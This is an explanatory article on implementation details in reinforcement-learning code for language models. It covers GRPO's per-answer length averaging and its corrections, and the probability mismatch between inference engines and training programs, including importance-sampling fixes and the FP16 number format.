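- Look at the KL divergence and the average answer length. If the new method's answers are longer, compare win rates at equal length.
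- Check the number of seeds for PPO and the number of prompts the judge saw. A gap of 42 to 30 on 100 prompts can easily be luck.
- If a language model is the judge, see whether the ranking survives a different prompt. GPT-4 reversed its preference between DPO and PPO summaries when the prompt stopped asking for concision.

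## Loss averaging and sampling mismatches in language-model training code

The PPO and DPO studies compared programs by the models they produced. A program can depart from the formula it is meant to implement and still train a decent model, so some researchers have derived the gradient on paper and checked the code against it. In 2025 they found two discrepancies in software that trains language models to reason. One is in how the software averages the loss over an answer's tokens. The other arises because one program generates the answers and a different program trains the model on them.

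### GRPO in one formula

Much of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt the model writes *G* answers, and an automatic checker usually gives each one a reward *R* of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. GRPO then maximizes the average, over all prompts and answers, of

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big), \qquad \hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

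Here n_i is the number of tokens in answer *i*, and r is PPO's probability ratio for one token. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token of a correct answer has an advantage of 1.73, and every token of a wrong answer has −0.58. The original version also subtracts a KL penalty. Many later programs drop it because they score answers with a rule-based checker, which, unlike a reward model, stays accurate on unfamiliar text.

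### Dividing by the length of the answer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that the factor 1/n_i has no place in a policy gradient. Because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, the gradient for a whole answer is

$$(R_i-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x)=\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}(R_i-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}|x,y_{i,<t})$$

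Every token gets the answer's full advantage, regardless of the answer's length. Dividing each answer's loss by its own length changes how much the answers count relative to one another, whereas dividing the whole loss by one constant is harmless because it only rescales the step.

Suppose a model writes two wrong answers, of 10 and 100 tokens, each with an advantage of −1. The table shows the weight on each token under four rules.

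| Rule | 10-token answer | 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over tokens (policy gradient) | −1 | −1 |
| Divide by the answer's own length (GRPO) | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Divide by all tokens in the batch (110) | −0.009 | −0.009 |
| Divide by a fixed maximum length (say 1,000) | −0.001 | −0.001 |

Only GRPO's rule treats the two answers differently. It gives the exact policy gradient for a different reward, in which a wrong answer gets -1 divided by its length and a correct answer gets +1 divided by its length. A model that can't solve a problem is therefore penalized less for a longer answer, and short correct answers gain the most. This may be why descriptions of the bias differ on its direction. Liu and colleagues emphasize longer wrong answers, while Lambert, in *Lecture 4* of his RLHF course, warns that averaging can push models away from long answers. Both effects exist, and the mix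 of right and wrong answers determines which one dominates.

Liu and colleagues also object to dividing by the standard deviation of the group. If one of eight answers is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the division triples the advantages. If four are correct, it is 0.5 and the division only doubles them. Very hard and very easy questions therefore gain weight relative to the true gradient. The division removes the extra weight that evenly split questions would otherwise have, so normalized advantages have a root mean square of 1 for every question whose answers differ in reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, is therefore not quite right that very hard and very easy questions get larger advantages than evenly split ones.

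Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), drops both divisions but still subtracts the mean. Apart from PPO's clipping, this is REINFORCE with several samples per prompt, which Ahmadian and colleagues had recommended a year earlier. Because Dr. GRPO's mean includes the answer's own reward, the best answer in the earlier example of four rewards gets an advantage of 3, instead of the 4 it would get if the mean excluded that reward. The two advantages always differ by the constant factor G/(G − 1), here 4/3.

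The division by length predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues read the PPO loss in five public programs (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) and found the division in all of them, although their own PPO formula sums over tokens. They suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length. The division has since moved from code into the mathematics too, in Lambert's lecture, where the formula for PPO's loss divides by the number of tokens.

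### What changed without the division

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition-style math problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had leveled off, whereas Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter. Accuracy was about the same with both methods. Dr. GRPO therefore saves tokens, but there is little evidence that it makes models better at math.

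The paper's main result is that a 7B model trained with Dr. GRPO scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition. The best earlier model of the same kind in the comparison scored 26.7%, or five fewer problems. But the training questions and prompt templates also differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to the loss. On three of the other four benchmarks, at least one earlier model scored higher than the Dr. GRPO model.

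The prompt template alone has a large effect. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 24.2% on five benchmarks with its developers' template and 33.1% with no template. After training it averaged 42.1%, so reinforcement learning appears to add about 18 points if the starting model is tested with the template and 9 points if it is tested without one.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that the bias contributed to a well-known observation about DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model whose answers grew steadily longer in training. Many researchers took this growth as a sign of developing reasoning. Their own measurements on 500 problems give the suggestion only weak support:

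| Average answer length | Correct | Incorrect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 621 | 1,039 | 1.67 |
| After (R1-Zero) | 4,965 | 8,206 | 1.65 |

The ratio of wrong-answer length to correct-answer length stayed the same while both kinds of answers grew eightfold, although a bias that lengthens wrong answers and shortens correct ones should have raised it. The comparison is rough because the problems that R1-Zero still gets wrong are probably harder than those the base model got wrong, and because the averages leave out answers that reached the length limit.

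In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), models trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer text than models trained only on correct ones, as expected if the loss is biased. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports experiments that trained separately on correct and on incorrect answers, and the bias could easily distort their results. Repeating them with the unbiased loss showed the same trends.

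### Testing the tricks on one codebase

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for averaging. The group, mostly at Alibaba, includes Shengyi Huang and Weixun Wang, who both worked on the PPO checklist. They noted that papers gave contradictory advice. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, while Dr. GRPO leaves out this step. GRPO averages over each answer, while DAPO, a variant from 2025, divides by the total number of tokens. Each paper had used its own models, data and software, so the group put the tricks into one program and switched them on and off individually.

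The training experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and an "aligned" version that had already been trained further. The experiments used three sets of 5,000 math problems (easy, medium and hard), and the resulting models were tested on six math benchmarks.

On the 8B base model, dividing the loss by the total number of tokens led to faster learning and higher accuracy than GRPO's averaging. On the aligned model, GRPO's averaging did better on most data sets. The group's explanation is that an aligned model already reasons steadily, so weighting all tokens equally is unnecessary or even harmful. However, the aligned models gained only about 2% in total from training, and the published settings list a single random seed, so the difference between the two averaging methods could be noise.

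When the training problems were easy, nearly all answers soon became correct, so the standard deviation of their rewards shrank toward zero and dividing by it destabilized training. On hard problems, the division made no difference. For base models, the best rule was to subtract the group's mean reward and divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

DAPO raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. This helped aligned models but either did little for base models or hurt them. Clipping affected only about 0.3% of tokens in base models, which fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that the clipping range hardly mattered. The aligned 4B model did best at 1.32, the highest limit tested, and the aligned 8B model did best at 1.28.

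**Overlong answers.** Leaving out answers that hit the length limit helped when the limit was 8,000 tokens and did little at 20,000.

The Alibaba group then combined the two choices it preferred for base models, the batch-wide standard deviation and the division by total tokens, and called the result Lite PPO. Lite PPO beat both GRPO and DAPO, but the group had selected the two choices on the same models and benchmarks, which favors their combination. Lite PPO is almost the same algorithm as Dr. GRPO. Both subtract the mean reward of the responses to a prompt and scale all tokens in a batch equally, so they differ only by one scale factor per batch, most of which Adam cancels. This assumes that the program counts tokens over the whole batch and not over each small portion it processes. The Alibaba group's results on base models thus agree with the derivation, and only its results on aligned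 models support averaging.

Lambert objects that dividing by total tokens makes long answers contribute more to the gradient, which may encourage verbosity. The exact policy gradient has the same property. A researcher who wants shorter answers can add a length penalty to the reward, where readers can see it.

### Two programs with different probabilities

The second discrepancy can arise even when the loss is correct. Generating text takes much of the computing time, so modern software uses a fast inference engine such as vLLM to generate it and a separate program such as PyTorch's FSDP to compute the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. The inference engine also produces tokens one at a time, while the training program processes the whole answer at once.

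The policy gradient assumes that the model being trained wrote the answers, but the sampling program and the training program compute slightly different probabilities, so in effect a slightly different model wrote them. If the two programs' log-probabilities typically differ by 0.01 per token, in random directions, the differences add up to about 0.3 over 1,000 tokens, and the probabilities of the whole answer differ by a factor of about 1.4. Over 10,000 tokens, the factor is about 2.7.

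The recommended check for RLHF code is that PPO's ratio starts at 1. If the training code takes the old probabilities from the inference engine, this check would reveal a mismatch between the engine and the training program. Common GRPO code instead recomputes the old probabilities with the training program, so the ratio starts at exactly 1 and the check passes, even though the answers come from the wrong distribution.

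Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew attention to this in a post in August 2025. With Qwen2.5-32B, they found tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0. Their remedy is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's gradient by

$$w_t=\frac{\pi_{train}(y_t)}{\pi_{infer}(y_t)}$$

If the inference engine is twice as likely as the training program to produce a token, that token gets a weight of one half. The weight can become enormous when the engine picks a token to which it assigns a very low probability, so truncated importance sampling (TIS) caps the weight at a constant. The follow-up paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports that TIS also stabilizes training when the inference engine uses heavily compressed model weights.

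### Ten bits instead of seven

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attributed the mismatch to the number format. Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit format with 7 bits for a number's digits. The older FP16 has 10. The next number after 1 is 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16, so 1.003 rounds to 1 in BF16 and to 1.0029 in FP16. However, FP16 has a narrower range and cannot hold very large or very small numbers. Standard software works around this by multiplying the loss by a large factor and then dividing the gradients by it.

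On answers to competition problems, the mismatch in whole-answer log-probabilities was about 24 times smaller with FP16 than with BF16. FP16 did not make the model better at answering. Without further training, the model scored 50.4% on one benchmark and 22.6% on another with BF16, and 50.6% and 20.1% with FP16, so any benefit must come through training.

To measure it, Qi and colleagues had a 1.5B model attempt each problem in a data set 40 times, and kept the 1,460 problems that it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Since the model can solve all of these, a sound algorithm should bring its training accuracy close to 100%. They ran this test in two frameworks, verl and Oat.

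| Method | Number format | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | BF16 | 73% (verl), 84% (Oat) | Collapsed early |
| With TIS on each token | BF16 | 82% (verl), 88% (Oat) | Collapsed later |
| With whole answers discarded if their weight exceeds 3 | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Plain policy gradient with importance sampling | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

On AIME 2024, the last method scored 39% and the one above it scored 34%. The GRPO corrections need an extra pass through the training program, which the group estimates takes about a quarter of the training compute.

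When Qi and colleagues ran all the algorithms in FP16, the differences between them nearly vanished. They first had to fix a bug in verl's version of Dr. GRPO. Researchers who ranked GRPO variants in BF16 may therefore have measured how well each variant tolerates rounding errors. The choice of framework also mattered, with an 11-point gap between verl and Oat in the first row.

### Is rounding the whole cause?

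Qi and colleagues call floating-point precision the root cause, and one of their experiments supports this well. When they kept training in BF16 but ran inference in 32-bit precision, the run became fully stable, though generation was almost three times slower. FP16 also helped with other model families and with a 14B model. But they observed that the mismatch grows before a run collapses, until one program gives a token a probability near 1 and the other gives it a probability near 0. Rounding errors of a fixed size would not grow like this. They suspect that training itself pushes the model toward states in which small errors have large effects.

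*Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the mismatch as an optimization problem and proposes a learning-rate schedule to fix it. In its experiments, importance-sampling corrections sometimes only delayed the collapse.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, add another source of error because a tiny difference in rounding can change which subnetworks a program selects. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the disagreement between training and generation in such models. It found that rounding accounts for the many small differences, while the choice of subnetworks greatly amplifies the rare large ones. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to record the subnetworks chosen during generation and reuse them in training.

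Yu and colleagues also showed why a fixed cap on the weights treats tokens unequally. If *p* is the training program's probability for a token and ε the difference between the two programs' log-odds, then

$$w = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

If two tokens both have ε = 1, the one with *p* = 0.1 has a weight of 2.55 and the one with *p* = 0.99 has a weight of 1.02. Capping the weights at 2 reduces the first and leaves the second unchanged, although the programs disagree equally about both tokens. Their method caps e^ε instead. With that cap set to 2, the weights become 1.9 and 1.01. The method had the highest average over five math benchmarks on all three models they tested.

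The method itself depends on a lower bound of 0.005 on 1 − *p*. Without it, the cap for tokens with a probability very near 1 is so close to 1 that the difference is smaller than the precision of the stored log-probabilities, and the cap clips rounding errors. Removing the bound reduced average accuracy from 34.8% to 29.0%.

### What the libraries changed

Yao and colleagues list slime, verl, SkyRL and OpenRLHF as libraries that have added TIS, and say that Oat has implemented and verified it. The list does not show whether any of these libraries turned it on by default. The *training inference mismatch* documentation for swift, another library, includes a setting that measures the mismatch without correcting it.

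verl has since replaced its first version. According to verl's *Rollout Importance Sampling* (2025), a migration guide from October 2025, the developers removed the original TIS settings and merged in a broader implementation. The current feature, which verl's *Rollout Correction* describes, can also reject samples outright. Two researchers who both report "verl with TIS" may thus have run different code a few months apart.

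Dividing by length still seems to be the usual choice. Lambert describes it as standard in GRPO, and his sample code for both GRPO and PPO includes it. *What Broke & Why* presents Dr. GRPO as a one-line fix for runs in which answers grow longer but accuracy does not rise. That advice would be pointless if libraries already summed over tokens by default.
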